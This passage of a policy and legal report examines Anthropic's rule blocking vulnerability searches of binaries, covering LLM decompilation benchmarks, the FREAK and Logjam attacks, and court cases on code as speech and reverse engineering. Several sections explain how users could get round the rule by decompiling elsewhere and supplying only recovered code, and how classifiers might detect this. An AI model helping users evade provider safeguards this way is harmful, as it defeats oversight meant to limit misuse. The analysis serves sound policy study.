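*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described an attack called FREAK. The attacker must be able to intercept the connection, for instance by controlling a public wireless network. When the browser asks for ordinary RSA encryption, the attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA, and the server replies with a 512-bit key. A bug in several major browsers made them accept this weak key even though they had not requested it. The attacker could break the key in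 hours with about $100 of rented computing, then read or alter the traffic. When the researchers announced the attack in March 2015, scans showed that 36.7% of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still offered export-grade RSA.

Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) announced a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. It affected Diffie-Hellman, another way for two computers to agree on a key. Of the million most popular websites, 8.4% were vulnerable. Diffie-Hellman relies on a large prime number that many servers can share, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

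The export rules were partly responsible for the FREAK and Logjam attacks. FREAK also relied on a browser bug and Logjam on a flaw in the protocol's design, and server operators could have switched off the old methods at any time. But there would have been no export-grade methods to exploit if the government had not made companies build them. The users at risk in 2015 included Americans, whom the limits were never meant to affect.

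This kind of damage comes from a rule that makes companies produce a weaker artifact, which then stays in use. The ban on disks did not require anyone to weaken a program, so lifting it left nothing dangerous behind. Anthropic's rule is similar because a blocked user receives an answer from an older model or no answer, so Anthropic could withdraw the rule without having to find and replace anything in other people's software.

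## Turning binaries back into source code

Volunteers needed about 1,000 hours to scan the printed books of PGP's source code and rebuild the program. Anthropic's rule for Opus 5 depends on how hard it is to do a different conversion, from a binary to source code, with a decompiler. If decompilation is slow and takes an expert, the rule will stop many attackers who have only a binary, but if anyone can do it in an afternoon, the rule will mostly stop people who don't bother. Language models have made decompilation much faster and easier since 2024.

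### What a traditional decompiler does

Kohli and colleagues describe how tools such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays work. The `times10` function from the start of this report, which multiplies a number by ten, is short enough to follow through every stage.

1. The decompiler reads the bytes as processor instructions. The nine bytes of `times10` become two additions and a return.
2. It rewrites the instructions in a simpler notation called an intermediate representation. The opening addition becomes something like `rax = rdi + rdi`.
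3. It traces how values move and where jumps lead. In `times10`, one number arrives in `rdi` and ten times that number goes back in `rax`.
4. It looks for patterns of jumps that match loops and `if` statements, and infers each value's type from the way the instructions use it.
5. It prints the result as pseudo-C, text that resembles the programming language C.

If the developer stripped the names from the file, the output might look like this:

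```c
long FUN_00101129(long param_1) {
    return param_1 * 10;
}
```

The number in the function's name is just its address. This example is still easy to read because it does only one thing. In the output for the router's login page, the array that holds the password might appear as `local_58`. When the compiler has rearranged the code, the jumps may no longer match any standard pattern. The decompiler then prints `goto` statements, which make the reader jump between distant lines. A record that the programmer defined to hold a user's name and password together may come out as unrelated pieces.

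### What a language model adds

A language model fills these gaps by guessing from the code in its training data. It may recognize a login routine from its general structure, rename `local_58` to `password`, reassemble the record and replace the jumps with a loop.

In most of the successful systems, the language model works from a traditional decompiler's output rather than replacing the decompiler. In tests by Kohli and colleagues, methods that started from pseudo-C produced code that behaved correctly 36% of the time on average, while three methods that started from assembly averaged about 5%.

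However, a model can write clean, convincing code that does something slightly different from the binary. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for vulnerabilities. Careful programmers check the length of a password before copying it, so a model might add that check to the router's login function even if the binary lacks it. The recovered code would then lack a flaw that the router still has.

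### Does the recovered code work?

Researchers mainly ask whether recovered code compiles again and behaves like the original. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) defines code as recompilable if a standard compiler accepts it without manual repair, which lets people test and patch it. Code is re-executable if, once recompiled, it also gives the right results on a set of tests.

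Kohli and colleagues add an intermediate measure of whether other code can call the recovered function. A version of `times10` that expected two numbers might compile, but a program that supplied only one could not call it. Their strictest measure compares the recompiled bytes with the original ones. Correct code can fail this test because a compiler may translate `x * 10` into instructions other than the two additions in the original binary.

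*SK2Decompile* (2025) compared its own system with LLM4Decompile, an early system from 2024, on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. LLM4Decompile averaged 42% re-executability. The newer system averaged 69%, ranging from 87% without compiler optimization to 58% at the highest optimization level. In *CoDe-R*, Zhang and Li (2026) exceeded 50% re-executability on a version of the same exercises with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and published their code.

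Kohli and colleagues ran a much harder test. They compiled 500 C functions for nine types of processor, at five levels of optimization, with and without names, which gave 45,000 samples.

| Method | Compiles and can be called | Behaves correctly | Identical machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile (2026) | 64% | 58% | 22% |
| FidelityGPT (2026) | 47% | 35% | 17% |
| SK2Decompile | 53% | 33% | 19% |
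| LLM4Decompile, from Ghidra's output | 42% | 26% | 14% |
| LLM4Decompile, from assembly | 14% | 5% | 4% |

SK2Decompile did less than half as well on this test as on HumanEval. The test covered more kinds of processor and used Ghidra's output, whereas SK2Decompile was trained on a different decompiler's output. Agent4Decompile led because it repeatedly repairs its code using compiler errors and the results of running it. When its code could be called, it behaved correctly about nine times in ten. Agent4Decompile ran on Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters.

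These figures are for single functions. Suppose a vulnerability depends on five functions, and each has an independent 58% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is about 7% (0.58^5). This underestimates the chance that somebody would find the flaw, because a function can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the flaw. But it shows why a tool that handles most functions correctly can still produce an unreliable program.

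Results also vary by target. Agent4Decompile reached only 41% on Thumb2, a compact instruction set that Kohli and colleagues say dominates the firmware of internet-connected devices. In a smaller test of conversion into C, another system recovered working code from 59% of binaries compiled from C, 27% of those from C++ and 10% of those from Rust.

### Understanding whole programs

A person who wants to know what a program does may not need source code that compiles. In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) tested models' understanding of binaries directly. They wrote 19 private programs, averaging about 17,000 lines, so that the code would not be in any model's training data. They compiled the programs in various ways and protected many against analysis, producing 262 binaries with six tasks each. The tasks included decoding a secret file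 format and undoing the effects of imitation malware.

The table shows results with the companies' safeguards on and a limit of six hours per binary. Some runs produced nothing to grade because the model refused or reached its text limit.

| Model | Gradable runs, out of 262 | Solved all six tasks, as a share of gradable runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 31.5% |
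| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18 minutes per binary and cost an average of $13.50. Without safeguards or a budget limit, it solved 88.0% of the binaries in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82.1% in one attempt and 98.1% within four. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, solved none, although it never refused.

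Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws in source code but was weak at understanding binaries, so Anthropic's rule blocking searches of binaries withheld less than the model's source-code scores suggest. Opus 5.5 is under the same rule and is probably far better at understanding binaries, so the rule now withholds much more from both attackers and defenders. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the test conditions differed.

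Software makers can also make conversion harder. PGP's publisher designed its later books for easy scanning, but companies that sell closed software often strip names and encrypt parts of the program. Spence and colleagues found that such protection defeated most of the models they tested, cutting Fable 5.1's average score from 5.33 out of 6 to 0.32 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50. GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the test, lost only 0.10, though its cost per point was 1.5 times as high.

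Smaller programs are easier to reverse-engineer. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 came within a point of the best human on two compact reverse-engineering challenges, while six other AI agents were much less consistent. Flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8, which may therefore serve the router's owner fairly well if the program is small. Larger programs can be too long for the models to take in at once. Among 4,000 real binaries, between 1.9% and 39.1% of each group exceeded the models' limit of a million tokens (words or parts of words) when decompiled.

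### Mythos Preview and closed-source software

Anthropic had combined decompilation with a search for flaws three months before it adopted the rule. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving the model stripped binaries of closed-source software, from which it reconstructed plausible source code. They then gave it the reconstruction and the original binary and asked it to find vulnerabilities, checking against the binary where appropriate.

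The team reports finding flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way. Some could let an attacker crash servers remotely, some gave full control of smartphones through their firmware, and others let an ordinary desktop user take over the machine. The researchers worked offline and followed the manufacturers' rules for reporting bugs. None of the flaws had a public fix in April, so the team published cryptographic fingerprints of two documents it promised to release later.

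This shows that a model can find serious flaws from reconstructed code, but not how often. Carlini and colleagues give no success rate for binaries and don't compare the method with searching the binary alone. The model also had the original binary, which suggests they did not fully trust the reconstruction.

They also expect defenses that work mainly through "friction rather than hard barriers" to become much weaker against attackers who use AI. They mean defenses built into software, but a format rule that relies on decompilation being difficult has the same weakness. In June, Aaron Turner of the security firm IANS said in its *Anthropic Releases ‘Fable 5’ as Guardrailed Version of Mythos* (2026) that Mythos-class models could become the industry's most powerful decompiler.

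### Games rebuilt byte for byte

Video games provide the most public evidence of how quickly decompilation is getting easier. Fans decompile old games to run them on new machines, modify them, or find glitches that help players finish faster. Many aim for "matching" decompilation, writing source code that compiles to the same bytes as the original game.

Decompiling a moderately large game used to take several volunteers years. The programmer Simon Willison describes how work on decompiling the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2* sped up enormously after the developer doing it switched to Claude Opus 4.5. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, projects for *GoldenEye 007*, *Super Smash Bros. Melee* and *Halo: Combat Evolved* had passed major milestones by October 2026.

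Matching suits AI agents because a program can check the answer. The agent writes a version of a function, compiles it with the original compiler and settings, and compares the bytes. If they differ, it tries again, and it can continue for hours without a person checking its work. Kohli and colleagues measured a modest version of this effect on 50 C functions, where one round of compiler error messages raised the share of code that behaved correctly from 47% to 59%.

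On October 15, the website decomp.dev, which tracked these projects and hosted tools for them, announced it was closing. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes the site's administrator, known as Encounter, as saying AI had broken "the community aspect of decompilation". Encounter could no longer tell which projects people were leading. Others were copying volunteers' unfinished work, completing it with AI and rushing out barely functional versions.

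The speed is partly misleading, because many of these projects built on five or six years of human work. Starting with less prior work can be expensive. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports on a reconstruction of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* in which 83% of the functions matched. Even at 10 cents per million tokens, 500 billion tokens would cost $50,000.

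Somebody looking for vulnerabilities doesn't need matching code, though. The reconstruction only has to be good enough to reveal a flaw that the person can then test on the original program. The effort of rebuilding a whole game is therefore a poor guide to the effort of finding one mistake in a router. However, the people rebuilding games know which compiler the developers used, and somebody with an unfamiliar device may not.

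### Whom the rule still stops

The strongest objection to the rule is that people can convert binaries into source code outside the provider's control. The leading method in the tests by Kohli and colleagues ran on an open-weight model. If someone brings only the recovered code to a provider, the provider never sees the binary. The rule would mainly stop people who don't convert the binary first, such as a router's owner who uploads the firmware unchanged.

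But conversion remains imperfect, so the rule still has some effect. Even accurate recovered code lacks the developers' comments, test files and history of changes. Claude found the Ghostscript flaw by reading that history, so it could not have used the same method on a decompiled copy. Errors in the recovered code also create false leads and hide real flaws. Checking the code against the binary, as Mythos Preview did, can correct some of these errors, but the rule applies again if the user brings the binary back into the conversation. Otherwise, the user has to do the checking without the model's help.

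Recovered code can also be recognizable. Agent4Decompile produced the most accurate code of the methods tested, but its code was barely more readable than Ghidra's output and resembled the original source less than FidelityGPT's or SK2Decompile's did. The repairs that made the code compile also added clutter. A classifier could learn to recognize such code for now, but this will probably become harder as models improve. In the account Willison quotes, the best game reconstructions should look like code a developer of the period would plausibly have written.

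The rule still makes it harder to recover source code, especially when the binary is large or well protected, or when the user has little skill. It already adds little difficulty for small, unprotected programs, and the difficulty it adds for the rest is falling. The rule can delay some misuse, but its value depends on how far the provider's model stays ahead of the tools people can run themselves.

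### Does decompiled code count as source code?

A rule based on artifact type has to either allow or restrict decompiled code. No AI company appears to have said publicly which it does. Cornelißen found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially bans reverse engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch announcement, OpenAI says it allows secure code review, refuses requests for demonstration exploits and will widen access for malware analysis, but it doesn't mention decompiled code. Anthropic has confirmed limits in Claude Code to prevent game cloning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*. Those limits concern what the user is making, so they don't show how Anthropic classifies decompiled code.

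The companies' behavior gives only a rough indication. Koebler reports that one user told others in November that Claude was "refusing to decompile anything". Yet Opus 5 gave gradable results on 256 of the 262 binaries in Spence and colleagues' test, so its safeguards stopped at most about 2% of the runs. This is consistent with a policy that blocks searching binaries for vulnerabilities but not reverse engineering in general. GPT-6 Astra produced no gradable results on the 64 game binaries, where the task was to trigger hidden features in a dungeon game. Spence and colleagues attribute its missing results largely to safety refusals.

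A company could classify decompiled code by its form and treat it as source code because it is readable text. This rule is easy to apply, but the easier decompilation is, the easier the rule is to get around. The company could instead classify the code by its origin and treat it as a binary. This fits Anthropic's reasoning better, because Anthropic is suspicious of people who search binaries on the grounds that they may lack access to the source code, and decompiling a program doesn't make someone one of its developers.

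Classifying by origin is harder because code may not show where it came from. When an agent decompiles a program and then searches it for flaws in one session, the commands show the code's origin. A classifier that judges the whole session can therefore apply the rule even after the binary has become text. When a user provides only the text, the classifier has to infer its origin from the style of the code and the request. It may wrongly flag other machine-generated code, which can look as unnatural as decompiled code.

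This approach would also restrict a factory that had lost the source code for its control program and recovered it from the binary. The factory may want to check the recovered code for flaws before relying on it, which is ordinary maintenance. A format rule is supposed to let users know in advance what they may do, but until a company says how it classifies decompiled code, the factory can only find out by trying.

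## Code as speech and code as a working tool

A company needs a reason to treat source code and binaries differently before it decides whether decompiled code counts as source code. Anthropic's reason is that people who search binaries may be outsiders. American courts have considered another reason, that text informs a reader while a program does something when it runs. They considered it because the First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech, but not laws that restrict objects such as burglars' tools.

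The First Amendment binds governments, not private companies, so these rulings don't determine what Anthropic may block. But they affect any legislature that wants to write a format rule for code, and they show how hard it is to separate code's role in informing people from its function as a tool.

### One method, two uses

Harold Abelson, a professor at MIT, illustrated the difficulty with an ancient method for finding square roots, in a statement that Judge Fletcher (1999) quoted at length in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The method starts with a guess, divides the number by it, and averages the guess and the result to get the next guess. These steps repeat until the guess is good enough. For the square root of 2, starting from 1, the next guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142.

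Abelson then wrote the same method in Lisp, a programming language. In Python, another language, it takes three lines:

```python
guess = 1
while abs(guess * guess - x) > 0.001:
    guess = (guess + x / guess) / 2
```

The last line repeats until the square of the guess is within 0.001 of x. A student can learn the method from this code and then run it unchanged.

The same file can therefore both inform a reader and function as a tool, so files can't be divided into two groups by use. Binaries have both uses too, since experienced programmers can read them, though with much more effort than source code. The court cases are largely about which use should determine how the law treats a file that has both.

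### Bernstein's unfinished program

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper, in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and in English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. The State Department required an export license for all three. In June 1995, after Bernstein sued, it dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the code and the English instructions.

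Snuffle was partly a protest against the way the government classified software. The export rules covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that nobody can work back from. Bernstein thought this was absurd, because a programmer could easily build an encryption program around a hash function, and Snuffle showed how. The government restricted the published code even though it lacked a hash function and could not encrypt anything until somebody added one of the many public ones and compiled the result.

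In May 1999, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The Commerce Department had taken over the controls by then. Judge Fletcher compared cryptographers' source code to mathematicians' equations because cryptographers use it to state their ideas precisely and let colleagues test them. The license requirement therefore restrained speech before publication. The rules also gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no deadline once a case reached the president, and allowed no appeal to a court.

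The government replied that it was concerned only with what the code could do. Fletcher answered that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could not cancel the code's protection as speech, and that a computer could not use source code directly anyway. The second point is weak because, as the State Department said in Karn's case, compiling the code takes little effort.

Judge T. G. Nelson, who dissented, accepted that academics use source code to communicate. But few people can read it, and Nelson thought the overwhelming majority of recipients simply wanted to keep their messages secret. On this view, encryption code is a building tool, and exporting it is conduct. The judges disagreed about whether to count cryptographers' use of the code or everyone's. Bernstein had submitted expert statements about cryptographers' use, while the government had submitted no evidence that expressive use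 was rare.

The court deliberately kept the ruling narrow. It did not decide whether binaries are expressive, and it accepted that much software is not. Less than five months later, in September, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the ruling in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the court later dropped the rehearing as moot. Judges have since cited the opinion for its reasoning, although it is not binding.

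### Junger's textbook chapter

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online to show students how computers work. In July 1997, the Bureau of Export Administration classified four of his five programs as controlled encryption software. The first chapter of his textbook, *Computers and the Law*, also contained encryption code. The Bureau allowed him to export the printed chapter without a license, but required one for an electronic copy of the book if it contained controlled code (Judge Martin, *Junger v. Daley*, 2000).

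This was the printed-material rule that Karn had challenged, and it again treated the same content differently depending on whether it was printed. A trial court upheld the controls because it thought the code's function outweighed its expressive side. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed. Judge Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He concluded that the First Amendment protects source code, and that what the code does matters later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for restricting it.

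Courts call that weighing intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that it is pursuing an important interest, that the harm is real, and that the restriction will reduce that harm directly and materially. Strict scrutiny, which courts apply to laws aimed at a message, is much harder to pass.

Even under intermediate scrutiny, the rule might have been hard to defend, because it allowed the chapter to be exported on paper but not electronically. The government would have needed evidence that the time needed to scan or type the code made a material difference to national security. It never had to produce this evidence for the Sixth Circuit, because new regulations in January 2000 had relaxed the controls on published source code, and the judges sent the case back for the trial court to consider them. *Junger* established that source code is speech, but not that the distinction between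 paper and electronic text was unconstitutional.

### A program that unlocked DVDs

Movie studios encrypted their DVDs with a system called CSS, and licensed players contained the keys. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked with two people he had met online to reverse engineer a licensed player and extract what they needed to decrypt the discs. Johansen was apparently trying to make a player for the Linux operating system, which had none. The resulting program, DeCSS, ran on Windows and saved a movie as an ordinary file that anyone could copy.

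Johansen published only the binary, but within months other people were circulating source code too. Eric Corley, publisher of the magazine *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, posted both on its website with an article about the program, arguing that a journalist has to show the evidence. In January 2000, eight studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits distributing technology designed mainly to get around the locks on copyrighted works.

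In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that barred Corley from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it. The judges took a broad view of code as speech, which would include even a novel written in ones and zeros. They did not distinguish source code from binaries, because programmers can learn from both.

But they treated a program differently from a recipe. A recipe does nothing until somebody understands it, decides to follow it and cooks, whereas a program may need only "a single click of a mouse", and the internet can then spread the results around the world. DeCSS therefore had both a speech component and a functional component. Because the order targeted only its ability to unlock DVDs, intermediate scrutiny applied. The order passed, partly because Corley had not suggested a less speech-restrictive way to stop the tool from spreading.

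The Second Circuit compared restricting DeCSS to banning skeleton keys that open jail cells, even if some keys have a slogan on them. The comparison makes speech and function look easier to separate than they are. Somebody can file a slogan off a key and still open the door, but the same lines of code in DeCSS both describe the unlocking method and carry it out. The argument from speed and scale is stronger. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who conducted the trial, had reasoned that people would certainly use such a program once it was public, and that every recipient could pass on a perfect copy. A book pirate, by contrast, used to need a printing press, which investigators could trace.

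An earlier case in the same court shows that plain words can also be functional. The sellers of a program called Recurrence told customers to obey its instructions to buy or sell currency contracts "with no second-guessing". The court held that instructions used this way were not protected speech, even though they were in words. The same words might have been protected if a customer had treated them as advice and thought about whether to follow them.

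### Haiku and T-shirts

David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, questioned how far a ban on DeCSS would reach. If a court could suppress code that compiles but not a description of the same method, he asked, "where exactly should the line be drawn?" To test the distinction, he collected descriptions of the method in many forms. A copy of the collection, *dvd gallery*, includes a plain-English version, a song based on it, and a T-shirt with decryption source code printed on the back.

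It also includes a poem that Seth Schoen wrote and contributed anonymously. Schoen (2004) explains that its 456 haiku stanzas give all the mathematical steps for decrypting a DVD. He wrote a program to arrange the more than 700 numbers from the original decryption tables into haiku. The poem also contains what was said to be the key from a licensed player, and the *Wall Street Journal* printed those stanzas.

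The studios asked Touretzky to take the collection down. When he asked which versions they objected to, they promised to respond "at the proper time", but by 2004 they hadn't. But the DVD industry's licensing body sued the company that sold the shirts. Trial testimony quoted in Slashdot's *If You Can Put It On A T Shirt Its Speech* suggested that wearing one in public might count as trafficking, so the owner could safely wear it only at home.

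According to *Other DeCSS Issues*, a USENIX conference slide about the case, the shirts and the haiku would all violate the DMCA under the *Corley* analysis. That is plausible for the shirts, because the order against Corley covered source code even though source code takes extra work to run. Running the code on a shirt also requires typing it in, as two secretaries did with pages of encryption code for Karn.

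Schoen's haiku has a better defense. A reader in 2001 had to understand the poem and then write a program, which is close to what the Second Circuit said about recipes. The judges didn't have to rule on the poem because Corley had posted the program itself. But Schoen used a program to turn tables of numbers into verse, and another program could reverse the process, so an unusual format provides little protection against conversion.

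### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company unless it stopped publishing the files for the state's residents. The company took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards. That November, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files "by any means" to people in the state who were not licensed or registered gun manufacturers.

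New Jersey's law restricts files according to their format and who receives them. It covers computer-aided design files and other digital models that someone could use to program a printer to make a gun or gun part. It appears not to cover printed drawings, and licensed manufacturers may receive any of the files. The law also covers files at an earlier stage than the federal export rule, which applies to gun files ready for insertion into a printer or machine tool. Defense Distributed says its design files aren't ready for insertion, but New Jersey's law explicitly names design files.

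Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that the law restricted speech. On February 12, 2026, a panel of the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, rejected their case. Judge Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Anyone claiming this protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates something.

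Krause rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code with music because playing or composing music is always expressive, and writing a score cannot by itself make anything happen. Something also isn't speech just because people can learn from it. A bank robbery can teach people how to rob banks, but the robber has no First Amendment defense. The opinion also cites earlier cases that treated aeronautical charts as tools, like a compass, because pilots rely on them directly.

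To decide whether particular code is speech, a court should now consider the code's technical nature (including whether it is source code or a binary), how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. The code's format is therefore relevant but not decisive.

The panel didn't decide whether the gun files were speech. The complaint listed many types of file without explaining which could program a printer or what each one communicated. Some were plain text files about gun laws, which New Jersey's ban does not cover. The plaintiffs had declined the trial court's offer to let them add details. The Second Amendment Foundation complained in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities and perceived gaps in the facts. That reasonably describes how the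 plaintiffs lost, but the new test will still apply after their case ends unless a higher court or the full Third Circuit changes it.

Commentators disagreed about whom the test helps. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), in the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology, calls it a new obstacle, while Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. Both can be right, because companies now have a clear statement that code can be speech, but a company still has to prove that its own code is.

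In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts disagree. The courts do disagree at least about the starting point, since the Sixth Circuit protects source code automatically while the Third Circuit requires evidence of expressive use. The practical difference may be smaller than it sounds, because the Second Circuit counted DeCSS as speech and still let the government restrict it.

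### From form to effect

Judges' treatment of format has changed considerably since 1999. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that source code must be compiled. The Second Circuit ignored the difference between source code and binaries when programmers could read both, and asked how quickly a program produced its effect. The Third Circuit made format one consideration among several. It is therefore legally safer for a legislature to restrict code by describing what it can do and how little a person has to add than by naming a format.

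New Jersey's law does some of both, and Krause rejected the argument that it was too vague to obey. A jury can decide, as a question of fact, whether a file can program a printer to make a gun, whatever else the file might be used for. The constitutional test is much less predictable. In Kaplow's terms, the law is a rule and the test is a standard, so a publisher can know that the law covers a file without knowing whether the First Amendment protects it. An automated classifier could apply the law's description of a file fairly well, but it would struggle to determine who was communicating with whom and why.

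The distinction between informing and functioning gives little support to Anthropic's block on searching binaries. When a user asks Opus 5 to find flaws in a router's firmware, the model can study the file as a text without running it on a router, much as a programmer could study DeCSS to learn from it. Anthropic therefore has to justify the block with its argument about who has access to source code, not with these cases. The distinction applies more naturally to what a model returns, since an explanation of a flaw informs the user and an exploit works when somebody runs it.

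### When a machine can follow English

Directness is a matter of degree, and it depends on the tools people have. For each of four versions of DeCSS, the table compares the work needed to unlock a DVD in 2001 with the work needed today, assuming an AI coding agent is willing to help.

| Version | Work in 2001 | Work with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Run it | Run it |
| Source code file | Compile it and run it | Ask the agent to run it |
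| T-shirt | Type in the code, add any missing parts, compile it and run it | Photograph the shirt and ask for a program |
| Haiku | Understand the poem, write a program, compile it and run it | Paste in the poem and ask for a program |

The right-hand column hardly distinguishes a program from a poem. Judges anticipated this. Judge Fletcher warned in 1999 that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power over speech. In *Corley*, a witness described early programs that could turn an English description into source code. The Second Circuit compared them to compilers and predicted that computers would increasingly be able to execute instructions written for people.

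The judges took this as a further reason to count code as speech, but it can equally be a reason to restrict English. If the government may ban a program because it takes only one click to use, the same argument applies to a paragraph that an agent can act on after one click. The Recurrence case strengthens this argument, because the court withdrew protection from words that people followed without thinking. An agent can carry out a web page's instructions without any person having considered them, while somebody else reads the same page to learn.

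A rule-maker could keep judging how directly a text becomes a working program by what the best available tools can do with it. The restriction would then spread from programs to textbooks and to documents like Bernstein's English instructions. Alternatively, the rule could restrict only what runs without an AI model's help. This would protect ordinary writing, but anyone could then send a working tool abroad as a detailed description for the recipient's AI agent to rebuild, much as volunteers rebuilt PGP from printed books, though that took far more effort.

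A more promising test is how much of the result the text supplies. Abelson's English description of square roots is complete, so translating it into Python adds almost nothing, whereas the request "write a program that finds square roots" leaves the whole method to the machine. A step-by-step account of an attack on the router supplies most of an exploit, while a remark that its login page mishandles long passwords only suggests where to look. The answer is the same for a haiku and a program that contain the same information.

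A rule based on artifact type would have to account for what the machine can do, though. Turning a lead into a working exploit once took weeks of expert work, but may take an agent only an hour. If a model can find the flaw and write the exploit given only the router's name, restricting text will not prevent the attack, so the rule has to apply to what the model does.

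## Copyright exemptions for reverse engineering

Someone who owns a printed listing of source code can study it without copying anything, but studying a binary closely requires making copies, which copyright law restricts. The law therefore unintentionally made binaries harder to examine than source code, and software companies used it to stop competitors from studying their products. Courts and legislators then had to decide when to allow the copying, and they mostly based their decisions on why someone wanted to examine the program.

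### Why decompiling copies a program

Copyright protects the way a programmer wrote a program, but not the ideas in it or the functions it performs. For example, a router's login page might accept passwords of up to 64 bytes, and anyone may use that fact. But someone who has only the firmware may have to copy protected code to learn the limit.

The leading American case is *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.* (Reinhardt, 1992), decided by the Ninth Circuit. Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is any fixed version from which someone can perceive the work, with or without a machine. A decompiler's output meets this definition, and so do printouts and edited versions of it. They count as copies even if the engineer discards them all and the finished product contains none of the original code. Lawyers call this intermediate copying.

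Running a program copies it into the computer's memory. The Copyright Act lets the owner of a copy of the program do this, but Reinhardt held that the permission doesn't cover turning the program into source code and printing it. Reverse engineers relied on fair use as a defense instead, which allows some copying without the copyright holder's consent.

### Sega and the game cartridges

Accolade, a small game company, wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a license, because a license would have made Sega the exclusive manufacturer of all its games. It bought a console and three game cartridges, wired a decompiler into the console's circuits and printed the resulting code. Its engineers compared the three programs to find what they had in common, then wrote a manual describing what a game needed to run on the console. Accolade wrote its own games from the manual.

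A later version of the console ran a cartridge only if it found the letters S-E-G-A in the right place, so Accolade added a standard file of 20 to 25 bytes to each game. This was the only Sega code it copied into its products, which were 500,000 to 1,500,000 bytes long.

Sega sued in October 1991, and the trial court ordered Accolade to stop selling the games. The Ninth Circuit reversed this after weighing the four factors that the Copyright Act lists for fair use:

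- Purpose of the use: Accolade was a commercial competitor, but it had copied the code only to learn how to make its games compatible.
- Nature of the work: the programs contained functional elements that nobody could examine without copying.
- Amount copied: Accolade had copied whole programs, which counted slightly against it.
- Effect on the market: Accolade's games competed with Sega's but didn't replace them, since customers usually buy more than one game.

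Reinhardt concluded that decompiling a program is fair use when it is the only way to reach the elements that copyright doesn't protect and the person has a legitimate reason for wanting them. Without this defense, a company could keep a monopoly on a program's functions by publishing the program as a binary, instead of having to get a patent, which is harder.

The ruling applies only when an engineer has no alternative to decompiling. An engineer may not need to decompile a program whose behavior is visible on the screen, as with many word processors. The trial court thought Accolade had two alternatives. One was to peel open the chips, but this would have yielded only a diagram of the same binary. The other was a "clean room", where programmers work from a written specification and never see the original code, but somebody would have had to decompile the games to write the specification.

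A little over a month earlier, according to Digital Law Online, another appeals court had decided an almost identical dispute between Atari and Nintendo. Atari had studied the binary on Nintendo's chips and had also obtained the source code from the Copyright Office by falsely claiming to need it for a lawsuit. According to *Comparison of Atari and Sega as to Copyright Infringement by Reverse Engineering*, the court would have accepted the copying of the binary as fair use if Atari had not also obtained the source code illicitly.

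If Atari had been looking for vulnerabilities, Anthropic's rule for Opus 5 would have reversed the court's treatment of these files. It would have allowed the source code, on the theory that people who have it are usually insiders, and blocked the binary. Atari was an outsider but had both files. The court cared about how Atari had got the source code, which nobody could have learned from the code itself.

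### Connectix and the PlayStation

Connectix wrote a program that let people play Sony PlayStation games on a Macintosh. To build it, the company needed to know how the console's internal software (its BIOS) behaved. In *Sony Computer Entertainment v. Connectix Corporation* (Canby, 2000), the Ninth Circuit distinguished four ways to learn how a program works: reading about it, watching it run, examining its instructions while it is idle, and examining them as they run. All but the first require copying the program, and Sony had published little about the BIOS.

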